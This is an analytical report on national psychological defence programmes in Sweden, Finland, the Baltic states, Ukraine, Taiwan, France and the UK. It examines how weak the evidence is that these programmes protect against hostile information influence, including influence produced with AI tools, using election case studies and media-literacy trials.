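# What national psychological defence programmes suggest for societal resilience to AI influence

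## What is psychological defence, and what do national programmes do?

Psychological defence is the organised effort of a state and its society to withstand hostile attempts to shape opinion, trust or the will to resist. The term is Swedish and dates from the early Cold War. Finland, the Baltic states, Ukraine, Taiwan and France do much of the same work, mostly under other names. In slides on Sweden's current agency, Christensson (2025) defined psychological defence as "society's common capabilities for detecting and resisting malign information influence" from antagonistic foreign powers. On that definition, the capability belongs to society as a whole. An agency can coordinate the work, but teachers, editors, election officials and ordinary readers do most of it.

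National psychological defence programmes defend against information influence operations, which are deliberate, deceptive and coordinated attempts, often for a hostile state, to manipulate opinion or weaken trust. Deception distinguishes these operations from ordinary persuasion. Krisinformation.se, Sweden's emergency information site, explains in *Psychological defence* that influence is undue when senders are not clear about who they are and what they really want. An embassy can legitimately argue its case in a signed newspaper article, but paying for two hundred fake accounts posing as Swedes to make the same argument is undue influence, even if everything they post is true.

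The operators often aim to do more than make people believe one false claim. MCF, the Swedish civil defence agency, lists two broader aims on its page *Psychological defence*: undermining confidence in politicians, authorities and other institutions, and eroding the population's will to defend itself. In *Increasing resilience in the age of disinformation*, Bergersen and Lönn (2026) conclude from European experience that fact-checking and media literacy are not enough on their own, because disinformation often targets trust rather than accuracy.

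States built these programmes to counter propaganda that people wrote and spread. AI influence is influence on beliefs or behaviour through AI systems, whoever is behind it. It takes three forms. AI-made content is text, images, audio or video that a model generates. AI-run accounts are social media profiles on which software posts and replies with little human supervision. Persuasive conversation is an exchange in which a chatbot argues for a belief or an action, openly or covertly.

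### Sweden, from wartime censorship to a standing agency

Sweden's first attempt at psychological defence went badly. During the Second World War, the government set up a State Information Board, which monitored the media and reviewed private letters, telegrams and telephone calls to counter anti-Swedish propaganda (Finabel, 2025). Niklas Rossbach writes in *Psychological Defence and Information Influence*, a textbook that Falkheimer and Pamment (2025) edited for the Swedish agency, that officials threatened the press with censorship, sent newspapers unpublished reminders about what to print, kept tight control of radio and asked local dignitaries to report on the public mood. A "people's preparedness" campaign also warned Swedes about enemy propaganda and later tried to raise morale. In 1943, secret attempts to "balance" Allied and Nazi propaganda at home discredited the effort. Swedes came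 to see it as something the state did to them, and the government shut it down before the war ended.

The post-war programme was a reaction to that failure. In 1950 the interior minister, Eije Mossberg, asked for a study of how to counter enemy propaganda in a future war, and he later took over as its chairman. The report came out in 1953, and a small permanent board followed in 1954. Psychological defence became the smallest of the four parts of "total defence", which meant preparing the whole of society for war. The other three were the armed forces, civil preparedness such as shelters, and economic defence. Psychological defence was meant to sustain the will to defend the country, on the reasoning that a demoralised population would not go on fighting, however strong its air force was.

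In peacetime the board did little except prepare, planning how newspapers would keep printing and how a press office would let the government speak at home and abroad. Sweden also chose to have no offensive capability of its own, which suited its official non-alignment and saved money. Rossbach suspects that Sweden may also have expected NATO to do the offensive work. Much of the wartime organisation was adapted from the discredited State Information Board, with a clearer hierarchy and more reliance on trust. The newer board was also more open, inviting leading politicians to its exercises and explaining its plans in speeches and interviews. Its first head, Gunnar Hecksher, was a prominent conservative serving under a centre-left government, and journalists competed for wartime postings.

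From the 1960s the board also funded research on propaganda and regular surveys of the will to defend, which always found about 70 percent of Swedes willing. Rossbach is wary of that figure because the questionnaires avoided any wording that might make respondents think hard about what a war would mean. He suggests the results may have bolstered willingness more than they measured it. The board was responsible for resilience and had an interest in the figure that was supposed to show it, an early case of a problem found throughout the field.

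Some journalists in the 1970s called the board a propaganda machine, and in 1985 the government reorganised it and again made it more open. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Sweden scaled back total defence, and by 2009 the few remaining tasks had passed to a general civil contingencies agency. That agency soon needed people who could deal with foreign propaganda, and it set up a unit that, unlike the Cold War board, worked actively in peacetime, for instance on protecting elections. After Russia's attack on Ukraine in 2014, Sweden began to rebuild total defence. A government inquiry launched in 2019 reported a year later, and the Psychological Defence Agency opened in 2022, just as Russia began its full-scale invasion.

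The two organisations share a name and much of their doctrine, but they do different jobs. Ördén's *A Genealogy of Swedish Psychological Defence* compares how official reports from 1953, 1983 and 2020 framed the problem of foreign influence. In 1953 officials treated it as a problem of war. By 1983 they had linked it with uncertainty more generally, and by 2020 they saw it as an everyday threat. Each framing gives different roles to authorities, civil society and individual citizens, and Ördén argues that the everyday framing causes the present difficulties of psychological defence.

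This may be because a wartime organisation can stay inactive until war is declared, so nobody has to ask how it behaves during an ordinary election campaign. A defence against an everyday threat operates all the time, in the middle of normal political argument, which is where accusations of state control of speech arise. It also has no obvious point at which anyone could say it had succeeded.

### The parts of a programme

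James Pamment, in a chapter of the textbook that Falkheimer and Pamment edited, sorts the modern work under four principles: resilience, threat intelligence, deterrence and strategic communication. These are categories for officials. For judging evidence it helps to break the work into activities that someone could test one at a time, and most national programmes contain some version of these six:

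1. Public education. Schools, libraries and agencies teach media literacy, the skills and habits of judging sources, evidence and motives in what one reads, hears or sees. Sweden also runs a campaign for the general public called "Don't Be Fooled".
2. Prebunking. Someone warns people about a false claim or a manipulation technique before they meet it. Most prebunking rests on inoculation theory, the idea that a warning plus a weakened, refuted example builds resistance to later persuasion. Governments sometimes prebunk by publishing intelligence, as the United States and Britain did in the weeks before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, when they prepared the public for disinformation about the reasons for the war.
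3. Trusted institutions. States fund public broadcasters, support independent journalism and try to run election authorities and courts that people have reason to believe. The aim is institutional trust: when a rumour spreads, people should have somewhere to check it.
4. Monitoring and attribution. Analysts track foreign accounts, websites and techniques, then try to establish who runs them and sometimes say so publicly. Much of the method comes from cybersecurity, including the habit of following named "threat actors" over time and coding their techniques in a shared vocabulary.
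5. Public rebuttal. Fact-checkers, ministries and volunteers answer false claims once they are circulating.
6. Legal or technical disruption. Governments sanction operators, take broadcasters off the air, seize web domains, prosecute, or press platforms to remove networks of accounts. The European Union sanctioned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in March 2022. During the 2018 midterm elections the United States allegedly cut the internet access of the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg troll farm behind the interference of 2016.

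Education, prebunking and trusted institutions work on the audience. Pamment describes resilience as independent of where a threat comes from, and in principle a reader who checks sources well does so whether the author is a Russian officer, a domestic fraudster or a language model. Monitoring and disruption work on the operation, so they require that someone can find, name and reach the operator. Rebuttal falls between these two groups and depends mostly on speed.

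Officials also hope that the parts together deter attacks. As Pamment explains it, if a population is hard to influence and an operation is likely to end in exposure and sanctions, the adversary can expect to gain less and to lose more in staff, tools and reputation, and should at some point decide that the attack is not worth it. He concedes that adversaries do not always act rationally, and adds that they differ in which consequences they mind. For example, some care a great deal about public exposure, while others hardly notice it.

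Many governments respond to disinformation first with legislation. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) collects 409 laws, draft laws and policies on false or harmful online information from 1995 to 2025, of which 282 are in force. The yearly number of new instruments rose from 11 in 2016 to 71 in 2025. The paper sorts the measures into six models, one of which is resilience-building. Criminal penalties for specific harms and "truth-policing", in which the state forbids false information as such, remain among the most common, although newer rules tend to put duties on platforms. The countries described below are therefore not typical, since most of them put more weight than usual on the audience's resilience.

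### How countries combine the parts

Sweden has a dedicated Psychological Defence Agency. Its main task, according to the agency's *Our mission*, is to lead efforts to coordinate and develop the work of other agencies and actors, and it also supports municipalities, regions, companies and organisations. In practice this means training, exercises, research and the analysis of attempts at influence, according to the agency's *Frequently asked questions*. Its authority over other agencies is weak. Swedish ministers may not direct individual agencies in their daily work, and participation in the cooperation structure that the agency runs is voluntary. Its mandate also covers only foreign actors. The work is spread across institutions. For example, *Making the National Centre for Information Defence (NCID) work* (2026), a briefing from Alliance4Europe, a group that tracks influence operations,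 reports that Sweden's central bank, not the agency, first spotted one recent AI-run network for hire on X. In wartime the agency would also have a mandate to conduct offensive influence operations abroad.

Finland has no agency of this kind and relies instead on schools and the public broadcaster, Yle. The national curriculum includes "multiliteracy", the ability to interpret and produce different kinds of text and media, in every subject, so pupils learn it in mathematics and art as well as in language lessons. Alliance4Europe notes that the government relies on Yle because Finns trust it more than they trust state institutions.

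The Baltic states, especially Estonia and Latvia, have large Russian-speaking audiences that Russian broadcasts have long reached. Media regulators in Latvia and Lithuania were suspending Russian television channels years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Estonia was slower to block channels and funded ETV+, a Russian-language public channel that opened in 2015. Volunteers do much of the daily work of countering propaganda. In Lithuania, people who call themselves "elves" have been reporting and answering pro-Russian accounts since 2014, and volunteers from Estonia's Defence League run Propastop, a blog that exposes propaganda.

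Ukraine uses nearly every part of psychological defence at once, while at war. Journalists and students in Kyiv founded the fact-checking project StopFake in 2014. The state blocked the main Russian social networks in 2017. In 2021 it set up two centres to monitor and answer Russian disinformation, one under the National Security and Defence Council and one under the culture ministry. After February 2022 the main television channels merged their news into one broadcast. No other programme here goes as far in disruption, and a country at peace could hardly copy it.

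Taiwan's programme is known for fast rebuttal. Ministries try to answer a spreading rumour within hours, using a short, illustrated and sometimes humorous text that is meant to be shared. Independent groups work alongside the government. The volunteer project Cofacts, for example, lets users of the messaging app LINE send a suspicious message to an automated account and receive any fact-check volunteers have written. The Anti-Infiltration Act, in force since 2020, punishes certain political activity carried out on the instructions of a hostile foreign power or with its money.

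In 2021, France created VIGINUM, a specialist detection service within the prime minister's security secretariat. It looks for foreign operations that use fake accounts, bots or other coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Its deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, told the news site The Record that the service does not investigate domestic actors or judge whether individual claims are true (Martin, 2026, *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation*). VIGINUM also cannot take anything down. Alliance4Europe reports that during the 2026 local elections, VIGINUM flagged four foreign incidents and its partners then blocked nearly 200 accounts.

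France and Sweden both restrict their agencies to foreign actors, which keeps them out of domestic debate, for good reason. The restriction also leaves a gap, because foreign operators can exploit domestic disputes they did not start. When protests began in France in October 2026, Alliance4Europe found that French grievances were behind them, with no sign of a foreign origin. The Pravda network, a Russian group of websites, still published 4,299 articles about them in 17 languages. An analyst limited to foreign actors may examine the network but not the protests, and someone has to decide where to draw the line between them.

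The United Kingdom has many of the tools for psychological defence but does not yet have a centre. On 22 September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would create a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" hostile state information attacks. Martin reported the next day that the Cabinet Office was understood to be leading the first work, and that it was unclear what disruption would mean in practice or what powers the centre would have for it. In October, *It's the Networks, Stupid* (Pryce, 2026) still described the centre's scope and powers as undetermined. By 19 November the centre had been announced and was being planned, but Alliance4Europe found its remit undefined.

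The centre's future role is still open to debate. Sophie Williams-Dunning, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, told Martin that Burnham's language goes further than the French model, since VIGINUM has no explicit mandate to disrupt anything. The Foreign Affairs Committee had recommended a centre in March 2026, and one of its members, Richard Foord, repeated in the UK Parliament's *Foreign Affairs Committee welcomes new centre to combat disinformation* (2026) that it should be public-facing, have a basis in statute and answer to Parliament. Markovic (2026), in *UK gears up for fight against Russia's disinformation machine*, reported that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science and Technology Committee, welcomed the plan but warned that it does not address domestic misinformation. Pryce, by contrast, wants domestic misinformation kept outside the centre's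 remit.

Existing British work is spread across several bodies. Government communicators have a handbook, Pamment's *RESIST 3*, for recognising and answering manipulated information. Burnham's reorganisation of departments made the culture ministry the lead for "information resilience", according to RUSI's *Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*. Foreign interference has been a criminal offence since 2023, but prosecutors have found the offence hard to use because they must prove that a foreign power orchestrated the conduct. Other bodies handle sanctions, domain seizures and offensive cyber operations.

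### Discernment and general scepticism

All of these programmes aim to make people harder to fool, which can be done in two quite different ways. One way is to improve people's ability to tell true from false. Mossberg's study assumed in 1953 that teaching could help people "to distinguish between false and genuine messages". Psychologists now call this ability discernment, and define it as rating true items as more credible than false ones. They usually measure it by showing people a mixture of true and false headlines and subtracting the average rating of the false ones from that of the true ones. The other way is to increase general scepticism, a tendency to disbelieve everything more, including true items.

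The two are easy to confuse. Suppose people read ten true and ten false headlines, and before any training the average person believes seven of the true ones and four of the false ones. Two groups then take different trainings.

| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Discernment (true minus false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 3 |
| After training A | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 5 |
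| After training B | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 |

Both trainings halve belief in false headlines, and both providers could advertise that result honestly. But only training A taught anyone to tell true from false. Training B made people doubt more of everything, by the same amount for true and false alike, and their discernment is exactly where it started. A researcher who had shown them only false headlines would have no way of noticing. (Real trainings can do some of each, raising discernment while also making people more doubtful overall, so a careful study reports both.)

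Outside the laboratory, people rarely see equal numbers of true and false headlines. If a person sees 90 true headlines and 10 false ones, then at the same rates of belief they would believe 63 of the true headlines and 4 of the false ones before training, and 45 and 2 after training B. They would believe two fewer false headlines but also eighteen fewer true ones, some of which may have come from the election authority or the public broadcaster. If the operation's purpose was to weaken confidence in such bodies, training B would have partly achieved it.

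## Did countries with these programmes withstand hostile influence because of them?

Governments that want a model for psychological defence often look to Finland or Taiwan, which have faced hostile propaganda for decades and remain stable democracies. Their programmes may have helped, but knowing how much Finland's did would require a country with the same schools, border and history but no programme. No such country exists, so people compare Finland with other countries or with its own past, and both comparisons can easily mislead.

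Other countries differ from Finland in much more than their programmes. About 68 percent of Finns say that most people can be trusted, against 12 percent of Romanians and Moldovans. Finns are also richer, and their press is freer. Balčytienė and Horowitz's *How to assess national resilience to online disinformation* describes an earlier study by Swiss and Belgian scholars that grouped 16 countries by their political, economic and media conditions. The group that looked most resilient consisted of Canada and the consensus-minded democracies of Western Europe, which had those conditions long before anyone wrote a strategy against disinformation. Sweden's first national strategy for psychological defence, the defence ministry's *Nationell strategi för psykologiskt försvar*, similarly calls the country's resilience fundamentally strong and points to stable democracy, high trust and a lively civil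 society. It also mentions the Psychological Defence Agency, but a country with those other strengths might be resilient without such an agency.

Attacks differ too, because hostile states choose their targets. If they avoid well-defended countries, those countries will look resilient partly because nobody tested them (though this is still a success if the defences deterred the attacker). But countries also build programmes because they are under attack, as Taiwan and the Baltic states did. Programmes would then be most common where attacks are worst, and could look useless in a simple comparison even if they worked. These biases would distort a comparison in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Many operations also fail for reasons unrelated to the target's defences. A fake news site that almost nobody reads in Sweden might have had no more readers in a country without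 a psychological defence agency.

Comparing a country with its own past avoids some of this, but something else has usually changed in the meantime. Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog, has surveyed Ukrainians' media literacy since 2020. The share scoring above average rose from 55 percent in 2021 to 81 percent in 2022. The obvious cause is the full-scale invasion, since no course could have done that in a year. By 2025 the share in the top band had fallen from 31 to 9 percent, which Detector Media attributes largely to a change in how it calculates the score.

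### What the Media Literacy Index measures

Much of Finland's reputation comes from one ranking, the Media Literacy Index, which the Bulgarian policy institute Open Society Institute – Sofia has published since 2017. Finland came first in every edition until the latest, *The Media Literacy Index 2026* (2026), in which Denmark leads by a fraction of a point. Finland is second, with Ireland and the Netherlands just behind, and all four are on 71 points out of 100.

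The institute does not test anyone's media literacy. It combines existing statistics, each rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

| Component | Weight | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Press freedom | 40% | Freedom House and Reporters Without Borders, 20% each |
| Education | 45% | PISA school tests in reading (30%), science (5%) and mathematics (5%), and enrolment in higher education (5%) |
| Trust in other people | 10% | World Values Survey |
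| Online political participation | 5% | United Nations |

Finland scores 34 points more than Romania, which is 31st of 41 European countries. Based on the published components, press freedom accounts for about 13 of those points, the school tests for about 12 and trust in other people for 6. Higher education and online participation make up the rest. None of these components measures whether people believe a false story when they are shown one.

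The institute acknowledges this, describing the index as measuring "if not media literacy itself, then predictors of media literacy" and adding a disclaimer about the complicated relation between education and belief. Journalists have been less careful. Bulgarian National Radio's *Bulgarians most susceptible to disinformation in the EU* took the country's low rank to mean that Bulgarians "believe misinformation the most". Monocle's *What other countries can learn from Finland's world-beating media literacy* (2025) said the index compares countries on things such as resistance to fake news.

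Using the ranking to show that Finland's programme works is also circular. The institute gives good schools and a free press a high weight because it expects them to protect people, so a country that has them scores high whether or not they actually protect people. The index also cannot compare Finland before and after it introduced the curriculum that includes multiliteracy, because the first edition came out the year after schools began using that curriculum. Finland's average PISA reading score fell from 520 in 2018 to 490 in 2022, which is probably the main reason Finland lost first place. That fall in reading scores does not show that Finns became easier to fool in 2026.

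Some of the data are also old. Freedom House stopped publishing its press freedom survey after 2017, so a fifth of each country's 2026 score reflects media conditions from almost a decade ago. This matters a good deal for Moldova, whose rescaled press freedom score is 18 from Freedom House and 52 from Reporters Without Borders. If the first figure matched the second, Moldova's overall score would rise from 31 to about 37, level with Romania.

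The institute has tried to check its scores against outside data. People in high-ranking countries tend to worry more that Russia's invasion of Ukraine threatens their own country's security, and fewer of them avoid the news. Both patterns have other explanations. People in Albania, Kosovo and Georgia are also very worried about Russia, even though these countries rank near the bottom, and people may avoid the news because it is poor. The index has not been compared with a direct test in which people in all 41 countries are given the same true and false items. Until that happens, it is best to read the ranking as a list of places where conditions look favourable.

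Using more indicators does not solve the problem. Balčytienė and Horowitz compare Finland and Lithuania on about 30, including both the Media Literacy Index and the Reporters Without Borders press freedom ranking, which makes up a fifth of that index. They present the list as a way to think about resilience, and argue that the attitudes and capacities of the people who do the work also matter. Adding up the indicators would count press freedom twice, and none of them measures whether a country resisted hostile influence.

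### What official evaluations have measured

Governments could have filled this gap by measuring their programmes' effects, but they have mostly evaluated how the programmes are organised. In January 2026 the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, published a study of eight Nordic and Baltic states. Its researchers relied on interviews, declined to rank the countries and called for studies of the programmes' effects. *Frontiers of Influence* (2026), from the Dutch security think tank HCSS, compares three wider regions by their institutions, coordination and societal resilience. Such comparisons can help an official setting up an agency decide who should report to whom, but they cannot show whether Estonians would believe more false stories if Estonia had organised itself differently.

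Sweden has lacked evidence since before its psychological defence agency existed. When the government asked for comments on the plan, Statskontoret, the body that evaluates Swedish public administration, agreed that the work needed to be developed and better coordinated. It took no position on whether to create a new agency, because essential evidence was missing.

The NATO centre later published the most detailed outside study of the agency's work, Sörensen and Pamment's (2023) *Operationalising the Framework for Evaluating Capability against Information Influence Operations*. It is a process and performance evaluation of the agency's courses, meaning that it covers how they ran and what they produced. Sörensen and Pamment surveyed people who had finished a course, asked the course coordinator about test results, interviewed experts and compared the teaching with national policy goals. They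 distinguish this from an effect evaluation, which measures what changed in the world because of an activity. To evaluate the effect of a public awareness campaign, for example, they write that one would have to measure people's understanding before and after it.

This kind of evaluation can show whether a course is well designed and whether participants think they learned something. Sörensen and Pamment acknowledge that organisations might have improved without the agency, because other institutions taught similar courses, the war in Ukraine was in the news every day, and a large disinformation campaign against Swedish social services was under way. The evaluation was also not fully independent, since Pamment works at a Lund University institute that the agency funds.

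No outside audit of the agency's effects appears to have come out since then, but the agency grades itself every year. Its annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025* (Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar, 2026), rates its results for 2025 as "good", citing about 18,000 people reached through preventive work, 37 written reports to the government, 435 participants in courses and exercises, and a new website with about 5,500 unique visitors. The agency also writes that its activities have increased awareness and resilience, but these figures count what it did and could all rise in a year when Swedes became easier to mislead. The grading scale is also lenient, because a result can count as "good" if it develops at least as well as in the previous year and as "satisfactory" if it develops the same, so an unchanged result qualifies for either grade.

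The agency also says its staff had time to produce more written reports partly because nobody ran a campaign against Sweden in 2025 on the scale of those in 2022 and 2023. A quiet year therefore improves the agency's output figures, whatever made it quiet. Judgements about results then feed into funding. Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar's *Budgetunderlag 2026–2028* (2025), a budget request, cites a government bill for the view that earlier funding increases had already given good results.

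Balčytienė and Horowitz compared Finland and Lithuania and found that neither had an explicit policy for defining or assessing resilience to online disinformation.

### The campaign against Swedish social services

Without evaluations of the programmes' effects, people argue from individual cases. Sweden's hardest test so far was a campaign against the LVU, the law that lets the authorities take a child into care without the parents' consent. According to Haag, writing for the fact-checking site Logically Facts, the campaign began as a Swedish protest movement whose members then sought support abroad. In late December 2021, several of them gave interviews to a YouTube channel run by the Egyptian blogger Mustafa al-Sharqawi. The claim that Sweden systematically kidnaps Muslim children then spread quickly, along with videos of crying families. The Psychological Defence Agency's *The LVU Campaign*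 (2023) traces the claim through Arabic- and Turkish-language accounts on Twitter, Facebook and YouTube.

The government responded within weeks. In February 2022, *Disinformation campaign against Swedish public authorities regarding social services* (Government Offices of Sweden, 2022) called the claims false and directed readers to information in several languages. But a year later, *Government taking strong action against disinformation and rumour-spreading campaign* (Government Offices of Sweden, 2023) reported that social workers were receiving threats and that the Psychological Defence Agency saw no sign of the campaign ending soon. EU DisinfoLab (2023), a Brussels research group, judged that the campaign had affected trust in Swedish institutions and might have contributed indirectly to Turkey's delay of Sweden's NATO membership.

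The agency still noticed some hostile influence about social services in 2025, but much less than in earlier years. Rebuttal and the agency's support for social services may have finally worked. The story may also have grown old, or protests over public burnings of the Quran may have taken its place. Sweden joined NATO in March 2024, so anyone using the story to obstruct membership no longer had a reason to. Swedish Defence University (2023), presenting the agency's study, stressed that very few counterforces had opposed the disinformation, which makes it harder to credit them with ending it.

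The case is not a fair test of the Swedish model either. The agency opened on 1 January 2022, days after the campaign took off, and its mandate covers only foreign actors, whereas the campaign grew out of a domestic grievance. Fact-checking could not have settled some of that grievance. An interviewee told The Local, an English-language news site, that many of the parents concerned think it wrong to take any child from its family, whether or not one calls it kidnapping. Researchers at Linnaeus University who interviewed social workers and journalists found that a lack of trust in social services was a key challenge, and they are following this up with a nationwide survey. The survey will measure current attitudes, but working out what the campaign changed would require answers to similar questions from before December 2021.

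### Romania's annulled election

Romania is the usual example of a country that did not withstand an attack. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had polled in single figures weeks earlier, won the first round of the presidential election with 23 percent. He had declared no campaign spending. His videos had spread widely on TikTok. Intelligence documents that the president declassified on 4 December described about 25,000 accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote, payments to influencers and many cyberattacks on election systems. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off.

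The court had to decide whether the process had been fair, which did not require estimating how many people voted differently because of the TikTok campaign. No published evidence settles that question. Fourteen candidates split the vote, and many Romanians were angry about prices and the parties that had governed them. Who had paid for the campaign was also less clear than it first seemed. The Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that tax officials had traced the funding for one of the influencer campaigns that helped Georgescu back to the National Liberal Party, a mainstream party in government.

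By the rerun in May 2025, the authorities had barred Georgescu and TikTok was under close scrutiny. George Simion, a nationalist who promised to bring Georgescu into power, won 41 percent in the first round, more than the 37 percent the two men had won between them in November. Since their support grew under this scrutiny, it seems unlikely that covert promotion had created most of it, though some voters may have been reacting to the annulment itself. Simion then lost the run-off to the pro-European Nicușor Dan, who won about 54 percent.

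Monitoring clearly failed in Romania, since the state described the operation publicly only after voting had ended. Annulling the election stopped one candidate but badly damaged trust, and we can infer little from it about whether Romanian voters were unusually easy to persuade.

### Taiwan's election of January 2024

Taiwan is the usual example of success. Before the presidential election of 13 January 2024, operators linked to China spread rumours about the ruling Democratic Progressive Party and its candidate, Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing calls a separatist. Some of the material was made with AI. In some videos, synthetic presenters read from an anonymous e-book of sexual and political slander about the outgoing president. On election day, Microsoft's analysts found a probably fake recording in which the businessman Terry Gou, who had left the race, seemed to endorse another candidate.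 Ministries, fact-checkers and volunteers answered many of the rumours quickly, including claims of fraud in the count. Lai won, and the losing candidates conceded the same evening.

The result is consistent with fast rebuttal having worked, but also with a simpler explanation, that most Taiwanese had made up their minds about China long before. Lai won with only 40 percent of the vote because two opposition candidates, who had failed to agree on a joint ticket, split the other 60 percent. If they had agreed, Beijing might well have got a president it preferred, even with the same programme and the same rumours, and people would now cite Taiwan as a failure. The ruling party also lost its majority in parliament that day.

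The results of earlier elections follow news about China and domestic politics more closely than the growth of the programme. Taiwan's ruling party lost badly in the 2018 local elections, and Taiwan then expanded its work on disinformation. The party won the presidency in January 2020 with 57 percent, but by then Hong Kong's crackdown on months of protest had made Beijing's offer of closer union much less attractive. In 2022, with the programme well established, the party again lost badly in local elections, which were decided mostly on local issues.

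The quick concession is better evidence than Lai's victory that Taiwan withstood hostile influence. If the fraud rumours were meant to make people reject the count, they failed. They were probably hard to believe because people can watch officials hold up each paper ballot and read it aloud. That would be a success for open counting, and nobody has measured how much the fact-checks added.

### Moldova's election of September 2025

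Moldova's pro-European governing party won 50.2 percent of the vote and kept its majority in the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025, despite a large Russian influence effort. The country ranks 35th in the Media Literacy Index, below Romania, which suggests it was vulnerable to such influence. In autumn 2024, police said that a network run by the fugitive businessman Ilan Shor had paid more than 130,000 people to vote as instructed, and a referendum on making EU membership a constitutional goal passed by about 10,500 votes. Before the 2025 election, BBC reporters went undercover in a network that paid people to post pro-Russian propaganda and taught them to write it with ChatGPT.

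By then the authorities had had a year to prepare. They fined people for selling their votes, searched some 250 places in one day, and excluded two pro-Russian parties from the ballot in the last days of the campaign. Officials and journalists also repeatedly warned the public about what Russia was doing. The Swedish agency gave training in countering information influence before the election, as it did in Romania before the rerun. Because all of this happened together, it is impossible to tell from the result what the warnings or the training added to the police work.

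It is also uncertain whether the defence as a whole decided the outcome. The governing party's support fell slightly from the 53 percent it won in 2021, before most of these measures. This time it won about 44 percent inside Moldova, and votes from Moldovans abroad, almost four in five of whom chose it, raised its total above half. Those voters live mostly in Western Europe, beyond the reach of Moldovan schools and broadcasters. The case does show that a country with a low place in the index can withstand hostile influence, at least when the state can also use the police and the courts.

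### Whether modest measures add up

Perhaps no single part of a programme has an effect large enough to detect, but several small effects together protect a country. Small effects could have mattered in the Moldovan referendum, which would have failed if about 5,300 people, or 0.35 percent of those who voted, had switched from yes to no. A trial comparing the votes of trained and untrained people would need about 310,000 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of that size. That is a large part of the Moldovan electorate. So a failure to detect an effect on votes is weak evidence that there was none.

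Whether small effects add up depends on whom each measure reaches. Suppose 100 people would believe a rumour, and a country has five measures that would each stop 5 percent of believers. If the measures work independently, about 77 people still believe it, which is a worthwhile reduction. But if all five reach the same careful readers, who take the course, notice the warning and look up the fact-check, 95 people still believe it, and four of the measures added nothing. Small harms can add up too. If five measures each made people slightly more doubtful of true news, the individual effects would be just as hard to detect. The argument that small effects add up is a good reason to keep looking for them, but it isn't evidence that the programmes worked, because it would sound equally plausible if they did nothing.

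Researchers could test at least part of this question by randomly assigning Sweden's 290 municipalities to four groups. One group would get extra media literacy courses for adults, another would get warnings about manipulation techniques, a third would get both, and the last would get neither until later. Participants would rate a mixture of true and false items before and after, so that researchers could tell discernment from general scepticism, and would also answer questions about trust in institutions. If the third group improves by about as much as the first two combined, the effects of the two measures add up. Classroom trials already use this approach to test single courses. Randomising whole municipalities reduces statistical power, and people talk across municipal borders, but 290 municipalities are enough to look for moderate effects.

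Sweden's psychological defence agency runs regional exercises in which staff from counties, municipalities and voluntary groups practise recognising and responding to an influence campaign. By the end of 2025 it had covered half the country's counties. It could easily have gathered some evidence on whether the exercises work by choosing the order of counties at random and comparing how trained and untrained counties responded to a staged campaign. It did not, but it could still do this with the remaining counties.

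Public broadcasters, courts and national laws reach everyone at once, so researchers can't randomly assign people to them. The best available alternative is to compare countries that face the same operation at the same time. Russian networks often publish the same stories in a dozen languages, which holds the attack roughly constant. A panel of people in each country, answering the same questions every few months, would provide the earlier measurements that the LVU researchers probably lack. The countries would still differ in wealth, schooling and trust, but researchers could see whether belief in a story rose less where defences were stronger, and whether that difference appeared after the defences changed.

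## Does teaching media literacy make people harder to mislead?

A sustained media literacy course can make people better at telling true from false, and the improvement can last for months. However, the best evidence for this comes from villages in the Indian state of Bihar, not from a country known for its psychological defence. Shorter courses have had less consistent results, and almost nobody has checked whether people who do better on a test also behave differently afterwards.

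### What the courses teach, and for how long

Most courses teach people to check who is behind a claim, to compare it with what other sources report, and to notice when someone is trying to frighten or anger them. Suppose a photo of burnt ballot papers turns up in a family chat. A trained reader would look at which account posted it and whether any newspaper has the story, and might run a reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture online. If the same photo appeared in another country in 2009, it can't show this year's election. (This works on recycled photos, but a picture that an AI model has just generated has no earlier copies to find.)

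Some courses also explain who owns the television channels, or why people favour claims that fit what they already believe. Researchers have tested this wider material less often. Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025), in *Combatting the Misinformation Crisis*, reviewed 80 experiments and found that 66 taught only how to detect false information, while 13 also taught how it affects people and society.

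The lessons in these experiments are mostly very short. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) lists examples of what earlier researchers had tested as "media literacy" or something similar, including a single tweet, a four-minute video and, at the longest, an hour of training. Finnish pupils, by contrast, are taught the subject repeatedly over years, in a classroom, by a teacher they know. We can therefore infer little about Finnish schools from such short lessons, whether or not they worked.

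### Learn to Discern in Ukraine

The best-known course for adults falls between these extremes. IREX, an American non-profit, ran Learn to Discern in Ukraine from October 2015 to March 2016 with Canadian government funding and two Ukrainian partners, including the fact-checking project StopFake. It trained 361 volunteers, who then taught more than 15,000 people from their own workplaces and communities, on the theory that people learn more readily from someone they trust. Most participants recalled the teaching lasting about half a day. They practised analysing headlines, pictures and videos by asking whom a story was for, what it left out and how it appealed to their emotions.

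A year and a half later, *Winning the war on state-sponsored propaganda* (Murrock, Amulya and colleagues, 2018) compared 207 participants with 205 people who had not taken the course, matching the groups on gender, age, region and education. Everyone read two news items, a sound report of a shooting on the Russian border and a manipulative story claiming that a school reform would remove minority languages. They answered questions about each, such as whether the reporter was biased and whether any point of view was missing.

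Participants scored 13 percent higher than the comparison group on the manipulative story. This difference is relative, so if the comparison group averaged 50 points out of 100, participants would average 56 or 57. They also scored 28 percent higher on knowledge of the news industry, such as which oligarch owned which channel. They did slightly worse than the comparison group on the sound report, but that difference was small enough to be chance.

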